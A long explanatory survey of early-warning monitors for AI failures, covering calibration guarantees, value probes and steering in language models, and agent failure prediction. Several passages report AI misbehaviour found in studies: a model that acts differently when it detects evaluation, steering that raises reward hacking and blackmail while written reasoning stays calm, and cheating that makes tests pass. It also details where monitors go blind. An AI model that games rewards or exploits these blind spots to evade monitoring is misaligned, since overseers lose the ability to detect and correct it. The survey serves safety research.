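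### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A novelty detector flags inputs that look unlike the training data, without using value estimates. It might catch the car on ice. But *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) points out that an unusual observation may be harmless, and that a failure may follow a familiar one.

Their experiment shows both problems. They ran OpenVLA, a network that controls a robot arm from images and instructions, in 100 simulated runs under each of several conditions. It failed 43 times with ordinary images, 83 times when a black rectangle covered part of the view, and never when they changed the colours. Across these three conditions, a detector that flagged every altered image and no ordinary one would have caught the 83 failures, but also flagged 117 successful runs and missed 43 failures. Oddly, the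 robot did better with altered colours than with ordinary ones, so other tests may not produce the same result. The 43 failures with ordinary images still show that a robot can fail often in familiar surroundings.

Novelty is most useful as a reason to distrust the critic's value estimates. If a detector flags a scene as unlike the training data, an operator can check the robot even if the value estimate is reassuring, though most such checks may find nothing wrong.

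### Repairing a critic with counterexamples

A designer can look for specific cases that a critic gets wrong instead of making it more cautious in general. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a loop that repairs both the critic and the policy. A search program looks for starting states from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. The critic then trains until it rates each of these starting states as unsafe, and the policy trains until the critic rates them as safe again. If simulation shows that the policy still fails from some of them, both train again. Once the policy is safe from all of them, the program searches for new failures.

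The loop's safety guarantee depends on how it searches for failures. A falsifier reports only genuine failures but may miss some, so finding none is weak evidence that the policy is safe. A verifier finds a failure whenever one exists. If the loop ends with a verifier finding none, the policy is safe from every starting state, but only in the simulated environment, which Boetius and Leue assume has no randomness. The loop might never end. Boetius and Leue report no experiments.

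The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go resemble this loop, with the attacker as a falsifier. The defended program learned to beat each attacker it trained against, but a new attacker could still beat it. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

### What Bellman calibration guarantees

The remedies so far try to change what a critic learns. Another option is to leave it alone and correct its output with fresh data. Ordinary calibration compares predictions with outcomes, but the outcome of a value estimate may be far in the future. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) compare it with the next reward plus the next estimate instead. A critic $v$ is Bellman calibrated if

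$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R + \gamma\,v(S') \,\big|\, v(S)\big].$$

Bellman calibration requires, for example, that the next reward plus the discounted next estimate average 0.8 across all states with an estimate of 0.8. The Bellman equation is stricter because it requires this for each state separately.

Bellman calibration is a weak requirement. In the corridor with the pit, suppose a critic gives every square a value of 0.5, and the data contain each square equally often. From A, the next reward plus the next estimate averages 0.25, because half of the steps end in the pit. From E it averages 0.75, and from the other three squares 0.5. The overall average matches the critic's estimate of 0.5, so the critic is perfectly Bellman calibrated. But it is useless as an alarm, because it gives the same value next to the pit as next to the goal.

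Van der Laan and Kallus recalibrate a critic by sorting states into bins by their original estimates and replacing each estimate with its bin's average target. They repeat this several times because the targets depend on the estimates, which change each time. They prove that, with a suitable number of bins, the calibration error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. The proof holds even if the critic's network cannot represent the true values.

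A statistical check of the critic's value estimates requires independent transitions that the critic has not trained on, and both the rewards and the estimates must be bounded. If the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated, that policy must also have tried the relevant actions often enough. To correct for the difference between the policies, the designer needs either an accurate record of how often each policy takes each action or an accurate model of what happens after each action.

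Accurate values also require that the states the agent reaches later are not too rare in the data, and that the original estimates already separate good states from bad ones. Suppose KataGo gives a 99% chance of winning to many Go positions, and one in 1,000 of them is a trap that it will certainly lose. If it wins 99% of the others, recalibration would lower all the estimates to 98.9%, including the one for the trap.

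A test on a simulated hopping robot showed the same limit. Recalibration reduced the calibration error by about 21% but did not improve a measure of how far individual estimates were from their targets. Recalibration is more promising when a critic ranks states well but its value estimates are out of date, for example because rewards have changed since it was trained. A small amount of current data may then be enough to correct the scale.

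### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a limit on future ones. Suppose we hold out 99 transitions from training and calculate the critic's error on each:

$$e = \big|\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big|$$

We sort the errors and take the 90th smallest as the limit, $\hat q$. If a hundredth transition comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the limit. This works for any critic and any distribution of errors, as long as the new transition and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

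UNIQ uses this limit to decide how cautious to be. It divides the disagreement between its critics in each state by $\hat q$. A result above 1 means the critics disagree by more than the usual size of an error, and the method becomes more cautious there. The division puts different tasks on a common scale. Without it, the hopping robot's score fell from 59.3 to 16.1 in one training run. But Upadhyay notes that $\hat q$ is a single number for the whole task and provides no guarantee for a particular state. Even the overall guarantee holds only at the moment of calibration, because the critics keep changing as they learn.

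The error in the formula also measures only whether successive estimates agree. KataGo's estimates stayed above 99% while it was walking into a trap, so this error would have been close to zero for most of the game. Bellman calibration has the same limitation, because both methods mostly compare a critic's estimates with each other. Only a reward or a final outcome adds outside information.

### Thresholds with a controlled false-alarm rate

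An operator may not need accurate values if the alarm's error rate is under control. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how to set a threshold for this purpose. Their monitor receives a safety score at every step of a language model's output and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies

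$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $n$ is the number of safe runs set aside for calibration, $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of them that would trigger the alarm, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 99 safe runs and a limit of 10%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. To find it, we take the lowest score in each run, sort these scores and set the threshold at the tenth lowest.

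This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10% on average over the calibration sets we might have collected, but a particular set could give a higher rate. A stricter version of the method keeps the rate within that limit with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, it would allow only three flagged runs out of 99.

The method counts whole runs, which matters because false alarms accumulate over steps. If 1% of safe steps fall below a threshold and the steps are independent, 63% of safe runs with 100 steps will raise at least one false alarm. Mahato and Ren set a threshold at the 95th percentile of individual steps, and their best monitor raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run with ordinary images.

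Schirmer and colleagues tested their method on solutions to math problems, using a separate model that scores the correctness of each step. False-alarm rates stayed within their limits, and the monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. More complicated monitors caught more wrong solutions but flagged them later. The average flagging times exclude the wrong solutions that each monitor missed.

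A monitor could meet a guarantee on false alarms by never raising an alarm, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that it catches failures. With false alarms limited to about 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of wrong solutions when it used the separate model's scores, but only about half when it used the language model's own confidence in its words, even though both versions met the guarantee. The same method can limit missed failures instead, but then it doesn't limit false alarms.

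### When deployment differs from calibration

All of these guarantees assume that deployment resembles the calibration data. They can fail even if the critic and threshold stay the same and only the mix of situations changes. Suppose 90% of a warehouse robot's recorded failures are dropped boxes, which its monitor always catches, and 10% are collisions with people, which are worse and which the monitor always misses. The monitor's sensitivity is 90%. In a busier warehouse where half of the failures are collisions, its sensitivity falls to 50%.

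The scores themselves can also become less accurate. Mahato and Ren trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal activity to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed runs where a rectangle covered part of the image, as in training, its AUROC was 0.972. When they shifted the camera image instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689. Even the second figure may be optimistic, because the training and test runs used the same tasks and starting positions. Similarly, one robot monitor's false-alarm rate far exceeded its target, and a sepsis score did poorly at a new hospital.

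If the critic becomes too optimistic in a new setting, the monitor stops raising alarms. False alarms then fall, so an operator who tracks only the false-alarm rate will see an apparent improvement. The operator can reset the false-alarm threshold for the new setting using about a hundred safe runs, which may take a day to collect. Checking whether the monitor still catches failures requires new examples of failure, which operators will not want to wait for in settings where a warning matters most.

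## Do language models carry an internal estimate of success?

A language model outputs text and the probabilities of possible next words, but no value estimate. As Li and Shi noted, developers now mostly train these models without a critic, and a model trained with one can generate text without it. But a model that plans its work and corrects its own mistakes may still form an estimate of how well it is doing in its internal calculations. If so, a monitor could read that estimate.

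### Looking inside the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer outputs a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that reads some fact from these numbers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this one to estimate whether a model's answer is correct:

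$$p(z=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at the last token, $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ using answers known to be right or wrong. For example, if the only activations were 2 and 1, with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 0.4, the total would be $0.5 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 + 0.4 = 0.4$, and the estimated probability would be $\sigma(0.4)$, or about 60%.

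A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by steering the model. They choose a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect value information inside a policy. An idealised agent that balances reward against randomness chooses its actions according to

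$$\log \pi(a|s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ sets how random its choices are. Xu and colleagues offer this as motivation, not proof, and the equation contains only the difference between $Q$ and $V$. Suppose two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.9 in one state and 0.1 and 0.2 in another. With $\tau = 0.1$, the agent picks the better action 73% of the time in both. It can choose well without any record of how much worse the second state is, so only experiments can show whether a language model keeps one.

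### A game with a hidden rule

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for such a signal in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used 300 conversations from a game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash. After each attempt, the user replies +1 or −1. The player has up to five attempts at each paragraph, works out the criterion between the second and sixth paragraph, and succeeds at the first attempt from then on. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's part in Qwen's style, which let the researchers control when the player discovered the criterion.

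They then fed the conversations to Qwen and compared its activations within the first paragraph after the discovery. In the sentence "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the player has met the criterion only once the dash appears. The value axis is the average difference between the activations after that point and those before it, over all conversations $C$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big(\bar h_c^{\,\text{after}} - \bar h_c^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

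The score of a new piece of text is the average cosine similarity between its activations and $v$. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

On 25 criteria not used to build the axis, the score separated the text after the key token from the text before it with an AUROC above 0.95. But a direction that only tracked position would also do well, because the text after the key token always comes later in the paragraph. The words that the axis makes more likely don't clearly show what it represents either. They include Chinese phrases for "figure out a way" and "bonus points", but the top two mean "other problems" and "omission". Results outside the game are therefore better evidence.

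### Doubts, bugs and ugly code

Jiang and colleagues had Qwen answer 455 questions from the AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, and then asked it whether each answer was correct. The score was higher on the word "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed, so the axis doesn't simply respond to agreement. The score just before the reply also separated the answers Qwen was confident about from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75. But this test compares the score with the model's own opinion, so a model that was confident about all the wrong answers could produce the same result.

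They also had Qwen attempt each question ten times. In 1,584 of the 4,550 attempts, it used a phrase such as "Wait" or "I made a mistake", which they counted as backtracking. These attempts had lower scores on average, and the score dropped sharply just before the phrase. The drop gives little extra warning to a monitor that can read the model's reasoning, because the phrase appears moments later. A monitor needs more help with errors that the model never notices.

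In a third test, Qwen processed correct and altered versions of 225 short programs, and the correct versions scored higher on average. The gap was largest when the lines had been shuffled, with a Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) of 1.05. It was 0.69 when single letters replaced the variable names, and smaller for logical bugs and syntax errors. Renaming variables normally doesn't change what a program does, so an alarm based on this score would react more strongly to working code with uninformative variable names than to code with logical bugs or syntax errors.

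### Steering changes how sure the model sounds

Adding the value axis to Qwen's activations made the model more likely to predict that an unfinished attempt would reach the correct answer. The model also backtracked less and wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Subtracting the axis had the opposite effects. This is good evidence that the signal helps determine whether the model continues or changes course.

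Steering towards high value did not always make the work better. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen was asked for a program that decides whether sorting parts of one string can turn it into another. Steering towards low value produced a long program with a rambling comment, and steering towards high value produced a short one with no comments. Both programs are wrong, and so is the one Qwen wrote without steering. All three report that "21" cannot become "12", although sorting the whole string turns one into the other.

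The value axis therefore measures confidence in the present course, not safety. Jiang and colleagues built it from text before and after a player had satisfied the user, in a game that involved nothing harmful. If a model's harmful plan were going well, the score would probably be high, as would a task critic's estimate. A low score can be a good sign if it comes before the model checks its work. Steering towards high value suppressed self-correction, so an unusually high score might deserve attention too.

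### Preference training moves the axis

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to make it more likely to give the preferred one in each pair. Jiang and colleagues used it to train 50 versions of Qwen, each to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The models picked their word 27% of the time before training and 88% after.

The training did not use the value axis, but it changed the scores. The chosen word had the highest score in its list in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. That is far below 88%, so the axis reflects only part of what the models had learned to prefer.

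The score rose mainly where the word appeared in the model's own response. In a check on ten of the models, the share of trials in which the trained word scored highest rose from 24.1% to 35.9% in the response, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% in the user's list. This supports the idea that the axis tracks the model's estimate of how well its own work is going, since a general preference for the word should have raised its score in both places.

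The training also affected unrelated work. Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the models to solve programming problems and to use their trained word when naming functions and variables. The models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they had when steered towards high value. Other words had little effect, and 11 models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it. A variable's name doesn't affect whether a program works, so an alarm that reads the axis might fail to go off just because the model used a word favoured in training. Ordinary preference training shifted the signal as a side effect, whereas in Hochberg's examples training weakened a monitor by penalising what it detected.

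### Political questions and evaluation prompts

Jiang and colleagues also scored about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, taking each score just before the model would start its reply. Requests to extract facts from a supplied text scored highest, making up 33% of the top quarter and none of the bottom quarter. Politically sensitive questions tended to score low. The lowest-scoring prompts included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. An alarm with a single threshold for all prompts would therefore respond partly to the type of request.

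These patterns were almost absent in the base model, the version of Qwen before its training as an assistant. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the assistant training created them. But they scored both versions with the same axis, which may fit the base model less well and could explain some of the difference.

In their last test, Jiang and colleagues used a version of Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, that other researchers had trained to recognise evaluations. It had learned from invented documents that a company called Wood Labs evaluates AI models, and it wrote code differently when a prompt suggested it was being evaluated. They built a new value axis for this model from the same kind of game. Prompts that mentioned Wood Labs scored higher on it than prompts that mentioned deployment, with a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.7, compared with nearly 0 before the training. If the scores follow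 bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69.

The model may associate evaluation with reward, or evaluation tasks may have clearer criteria for success. Either way, if a developer set an alarm threshold from this model's test runs, the alarm would sound too often in deployment, where scores are lower. However, this is an artificial model, and other models may not behave this way.

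### Value neurons and prediction-error neurons

Xu and colleagues trained a value probe, a small neural network that takes the activations of an already trained language model as input. The probe learns by the temporal-difference (TD) method to estimate the model's chance of success from the current point in the text, such as its chance of answering a maths problem correctly.

Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights. The probe's AUROC barely fell even when less than 1% of the inputs remained. They call these remaining inputs "value neurons", using "neuron" to mean one number in the list of activations.

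A second probe predicts the TD error, which is the change in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next. To measure it, Xu and colleagues had the model finish its answer several times from the end of each paragraph. If eight of ten attempts succeed from the end of one paragraph but only three of ten from the end of the next, the TD error is about −0.5. They used the same method as before to find the neurons that matter most for this prediction, and named them dopamine neurons after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards. In their examples, the activity of one such neuron peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

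The overall result is weaker than these examples suggest. Averaged over all layers of one model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors was 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. That figure includes only paragraphs in which the chance of success changed by more than 0.3, and a monitor can't identify those in advance. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 reduced the correlation to 0.15. The signal still helped in choosing between drafts. When three models wrote four versions of each paragraph and kept the one that the probe scored highest, they solved 72.3% of problems on average, compared with 66.1% when they chose at random.

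Xu and colleagues also set 1% of the activations in a single layer to zero. Zeroing the value neurons reduced one model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to between 1% and 37%, depending on the layer, while zeroing random neurons had little effect. This shows that the value neurons are important for reasoning, but damaging anything that reasoning depends on would have the same effect. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

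### Compared with what the model says

The easiest alternative to reading activations is to ask the model how confident it is. Xu and colleagues compared several ways to predict, before a model starts its answer, whether that answer will be correct. The table gives the average AUROC for four small models.

| Signal | Maths problems | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.71 | 0.63 |
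| Linear probe on all activations | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Length of the question | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Value neurons did better than stated confidence in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. But the length of a maths question worked almost as well as the neurons, so much of their signal may reflect how hard the question is. Knowing the difficulty would not help a monitor tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same question. The comparison also favours the neurons, because Xu and colleagues used whichever number of neurons gave the best result. On another set of maths problems, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8 at the end of a completed answer, when the model could draw on all its reasoning.

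Other studies find that models' statements leave out some of their internal information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes on a model that forecasts events. The probes produced well-calibrated probabilities, although the model's stated probabilities were overconfident. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with internal probability signals in 30 models. Prompts that made the models sound more confident did not bring their stated confidence closer to the internal signals.

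*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in a small Qwen base model, one direction predicted the model's accuracy and another predicted its stated confidence. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. This is a problem for the value axis, which Jiang and colleagues tested on maths mostly against what Qwen said about its answers. The axis may therefore lie closer to the direction for stated confidence than to the one for accuracy.

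A related direction seems to contain more than confidence. In *How's it going*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models to move through a maze of emoji, some of which earned rewards or punishments. By comparing the activations for moves that led to rewards with those for moves that led to punishments, they found a "functional welfare axis", which they describe as an estimate of how well things are going for the model's goals. The axis also influences backtracking and confidence. According to the paper's summary, it tracked whether answers to maths and general-knowledge questions were correct, even among answers with similar confidence. It was also present in models never exposed to the maze.

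Activations can still be a poor guide to correctness. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe explained 58% of the variation in a calibrated measure of the model's confidence, but activations distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. Even a monitor that measured a model's confidence perfectly would be wrong wherever that confidence was misplaced.

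### Why a probe can go out of date

A probe estimates the success of the policy that produced its training data. Suppose a model solves 30% of some type of problem, and further training raises this to 90%. An unchanged probe may still predict 30% and raise alarms on work that usually succeeds. If the training makes the model worse at something, the probe may miss the new failures. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that probes may need refreshing when the policy changes substantially.

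Xu and colleagues identified value neurons separately in a base model and in two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. About 45% of the base model's top 1% of neurons were also in the top 1% of each trained version. That is far more than chance would produce, so the signal was probably there before the training. More than half of the selected neurons differed, but some of that difference may come from the selection method, because they did not establish that two probes trained on different runs of the same model would pick the same neurons.

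### Larger models and harmful outcomes

The evidence for the value axis in a larger model comes from Jiang and colleagues' own work on Nemotron, with an AUROC of about 0.8 on held-out criteria. They did not repeat the maths and steering experiments on that model. Xu and colleagues did not test models with more than 32 billion parameters. They thank Nell Watson for an independent replication but do not report its results.

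*functional-wellbeing*, by davidafrica, reports early results from an outside replication of the functional welfare axis. In Qwen models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, the directions for reward and punishment became opposed, with cosine similarities of −0.54 and −0.86. In a Llama model that failed to master the maze, the similarity was 0.09. All of these models are small by current standards.

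Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested whether their signals can warn of harmful actions. Jiang and colleagues suggest studying whether training a model to misbehave raises the score of its harmful actions. If it does, an alarm triggered by low scores would miss those actions in the models where a warning is most needed.

The closest evidence on harm comes from a study of emotions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identifies directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to words such as "desperate" and "calm". Steering the model with such directions changed how often it hacked rewards and blackmailed people. The news site The Decoder reports that strengthening "desperate" led to more reward hacking, sometimes while the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. In those cases, a monitor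 that read only the text would have missed the change.

Anthropic suggests that models might cheat less on programming tasks if they learned not to associate failing tests with desperation. If desperation accompanies a low internal value estimate, a drop in that estimate might warn that a model is about to cheat. The emotion experiments did not measure value, so they cannot establish this on their own. A cheat that makes the tests pass could also raise the estimate again.

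## How early can a failing run be recognised?

Several monitors for language-model agents predict failure with a reported AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94, yet alarms in the first few steps of a run are often little better than guesses. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that these findings are compatible because much of the high accuracy comes from recognising difficult tasks, which a monitor can do without watching the agent. These monitors also learn from records of task failure rather than records of harm.

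### A score of 0.90 without watching the run

Their example uses two programming tasks from Django, a toolkit for building websites. One agent attempted each task ten times. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second a 90% risk.

The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. One pair is the other way round. In the remaining 18, both runs come from the same task, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Among runs of the same task, it is 0.50, or chance. The predictor can tell which task is harder, but it can't help an operator decide whether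 the run in progress is going wrong.

The usual figure, pooled AUROC, is a weighted average of the two kinds of comparison:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

$w$ is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. It is 18% in the Django example, but it shrinks as a benchmark grows. With ten runs of each of 500 tasks, a failed run can be paired with at most nine successes from its own task but perhaps thousands from other tasks. In one such collection, $w$ is about 0.07%. If a monitor went from guessing to perfectly separating failed runs from successful ones within each task, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

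### What monitors detect within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested predictors on about 164,000 recorded runs from four collections in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. Two collections contain programming work, one with 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models and the other with 67,074 runs by a large Qwen model. A third has 6,834 runs by 17 models across ten kinds of work. The last has 10,000 programming runs by two open models whose internal activations the researchers could recompute. Across these collections, more than 99.93% of the pairs of runs used to calculate pooled AUROC compare different tasks or different models.

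The table shows the results for the Llama agents. A turn is one action by the agent and the response to it.

| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the failure rate for that model and task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

For the Qwen agent, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through turn 20. Monitors from other research groups did no better early on. EarlyEval, a system designed to predict failures early, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the Qwen agent acted. But its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.50 at that point and 0.49 to 0.52 after the first step.

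Linear probes on the internal activations of the two open models did not solve the problem either, with an average within-task AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. For one of these models, the data ruled out an early AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal. Probes on the same activations could identify almost perfectly which software project the agent was working on. A probe can therefore appear to detect an internal estimate of success when it is mostly identifying the task.

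In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) reached a similar conclusion with seven more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. They scored the difficulty of each programming task by the share of 16 other models that failed it. This score alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92, while monitors that read the first 20 steps of a run reached about 0.62. Adding a monitor's score to a predictor that already used task difficulty and the model's identity did not measurably improve it.

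Each model attempted each task only once, so any pair of runs on the same task compares two different models. In these pairs, the monitors ranked the failed run as riskier about 68% of the time when the weaker model had failed, but only 42% of the time when the stronger one had, because they had largely learned to recognise weak models.

Many failures remain for a better monitor to predict. In a smaller set of repeated runs by two older models, Shi and Assunção attribute 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs by the same model on the same task. However, some of these runs may still be undecided at step 20, like corridor walks whose outcomes depend on the remaining coin tosses.

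### Later steps and weaker agents

The signal gets stronger as a run goes on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed the 63,657 Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns and found that within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. This comparison uses the same runs throughout, so it avoids a problem that could make the rise in the table misleading, which is that short runs drop out before the later checkpoints.

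Failures of weaker agents are also easier to recognise. Among the 17 models in the mixed collection, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The smallest Llama model's failures were also easier to predict than the largest one's. The models differ in more than ability, so this is only an association. If the pattern holds more widely, a monitor that works on today's agents may become less useful as agents improve.

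Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how accurate an early alarm would have to be by applying artificial monitors with chosen levels of accuracy to recorded runs of one model. Each monitor could stop a run after five turns and save the run's remaining tokens for other tasks. Stopping runs increased the number of tasks solved only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. Real monitors had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55 after five turns.

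These thresholds apply to saving computation. An alarm that prevents serious accidents could be worthwhile at a much lower accuracy, because one accident may do more harm than many unnecessary stops. But the experiments contain no labels for harm, so they can't show how accurate such an alarm would be. Knowing that a task is difficult can also help an operator decide which runs to supervise before they start.

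### Confidence during a long search

An agent's stated confidence also becomes more informative late in a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on five open models search the web for answers to difficult questions and give a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step. The final score separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the runs, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the runs were 90% complete.

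Li and colleagues trace much of this to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one abandoned line of search, and the average run contained 8.5. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. The fourth search led it to the right man, and its confidence rose to 85% at the next step. An alarm set at 60% would have interrupted this run just before it found the answer.

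Confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome before the last change of direction and became more informative after it. This pattern also appeared among questions of similar difficulty. However, the AUROC figures pool different questions, so part of the 0.85 AUROC may reflect differences in question difficulty.

The signal came earlier in tasks where agents typed commands into a computer. Halfway through, confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that commands leave lasting changes, such as edited files, that make it harder to start again, and these agents did change direction less often. The earlier signal is encouraging because an agent that can change files can do more damage than one that only reads web pages. But the labels recorded only whether the agent finished the task, not whether it damaged anything.

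A live monitor also can't know when a run is half finished. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that one monitor reached an AUROC of 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run, but only 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that gave it a similar amount to read. The length of a run is a clue to its outcome, and a checkpoint defined as a fraction of that length reveals the length in advance.

In the study by Li and colleagues, 68% of the runs flagged at the midpoint for a confidence below 80% went on to fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end of the run, 95% of the runs flagged at the same threshold had failed, and they made up 46% of all failures. A warning at the end is useful if nobody has acted on the answer yet, but not if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a database.

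### Labelling the moment a run goes wrong

The training labels may be part of the problem. If a run fails at step 30, many developers label all 30 steps as failing, although the first ten may be identical to those of a successful run. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead had a Gemini model find the first serious error that the agent never corrected in each failed run, and labelled only the steps from that error onwards as failing.

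The monitor counts visible signs of trouble, such as repeated clicks and error messages. It also asks the agent ten times what it would do next and measures how much the answers differ. Across 2,183 runs by agents built on five models, the two signals together distinguished failing from healthy steps with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.85, depending on the model and the websites. These figures include late steps and pool different tasks, so they don't contradict the poor results for early steps within a single task.

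The new labels reduced false alarms. With a risk threshold of 50%, monitors trained on final outcomes would have stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, while those trained on the new labels would have stopped about 28%. When Pan and colleagues set the threshold to stop at most 20% of successful runs, the best version caught 44% of failures after the error but before the run ended.

In one run, the agent had to set a date in January 2030. At step 8 it clicked "Previous Month" instead of opening the list of years, and the estimated risk crossed the threshold. The agent kept clicking around the calendar until it reached the 30-step limit, so an operator would have had 22 steps to intervene. This failure was easy to see and would not have hurt anyone.

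### Replaying a run from every step

A judge who reads a failed run marks the step that looks wrong, but the run may already have been lost by then, or the agent may have been able to recover. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the chance of success directly. They rebuilt the computer's exact state after a given step of a failed run, handed the agent its own history and let it continue many times with fresh random choices. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the prefix value,

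$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t,\ \text{remaining steps}],$$

where $h_t$ is everything that happened up to step $t$. This is the number that a task critic should output, and Xu and colleagues estimated it in much the same way after each paragraph of a model's answer.

In a failed run, the value starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero, so the drops add up to that success rate. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if a single drop is at least half of the total, and erosion otherwise. For example, a run whose value goes from 0.6 to 0.5, 0.1 and then 0 is a cliff, while one that goes from 0.6 to 0.45, 0.3, 0.15 and then 0 is erosion.

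How early a value-based alarm can warn of failure depends on whether the agent's chances erode gradually or drop suddenly, as at a cliff. During erosion, an exact critic's estimates would decline steadily, so an operator could intervene while the agent still had a reasonable chance of success. Before a cliff, the estimates may be normal, so the alarm could go off only after the drop. A warning would then help only if the run could be restarted or if someone more capable than the agent could take over.

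Of 47 failed programming runs by a mid-sized Qwen model, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. The largest drop in success rate typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. The agent had usually just read a file or run a search and adopted a wrong explanation of the bug. In one run, a search that led the agent to the wrong part of the program cut its success rate from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32.

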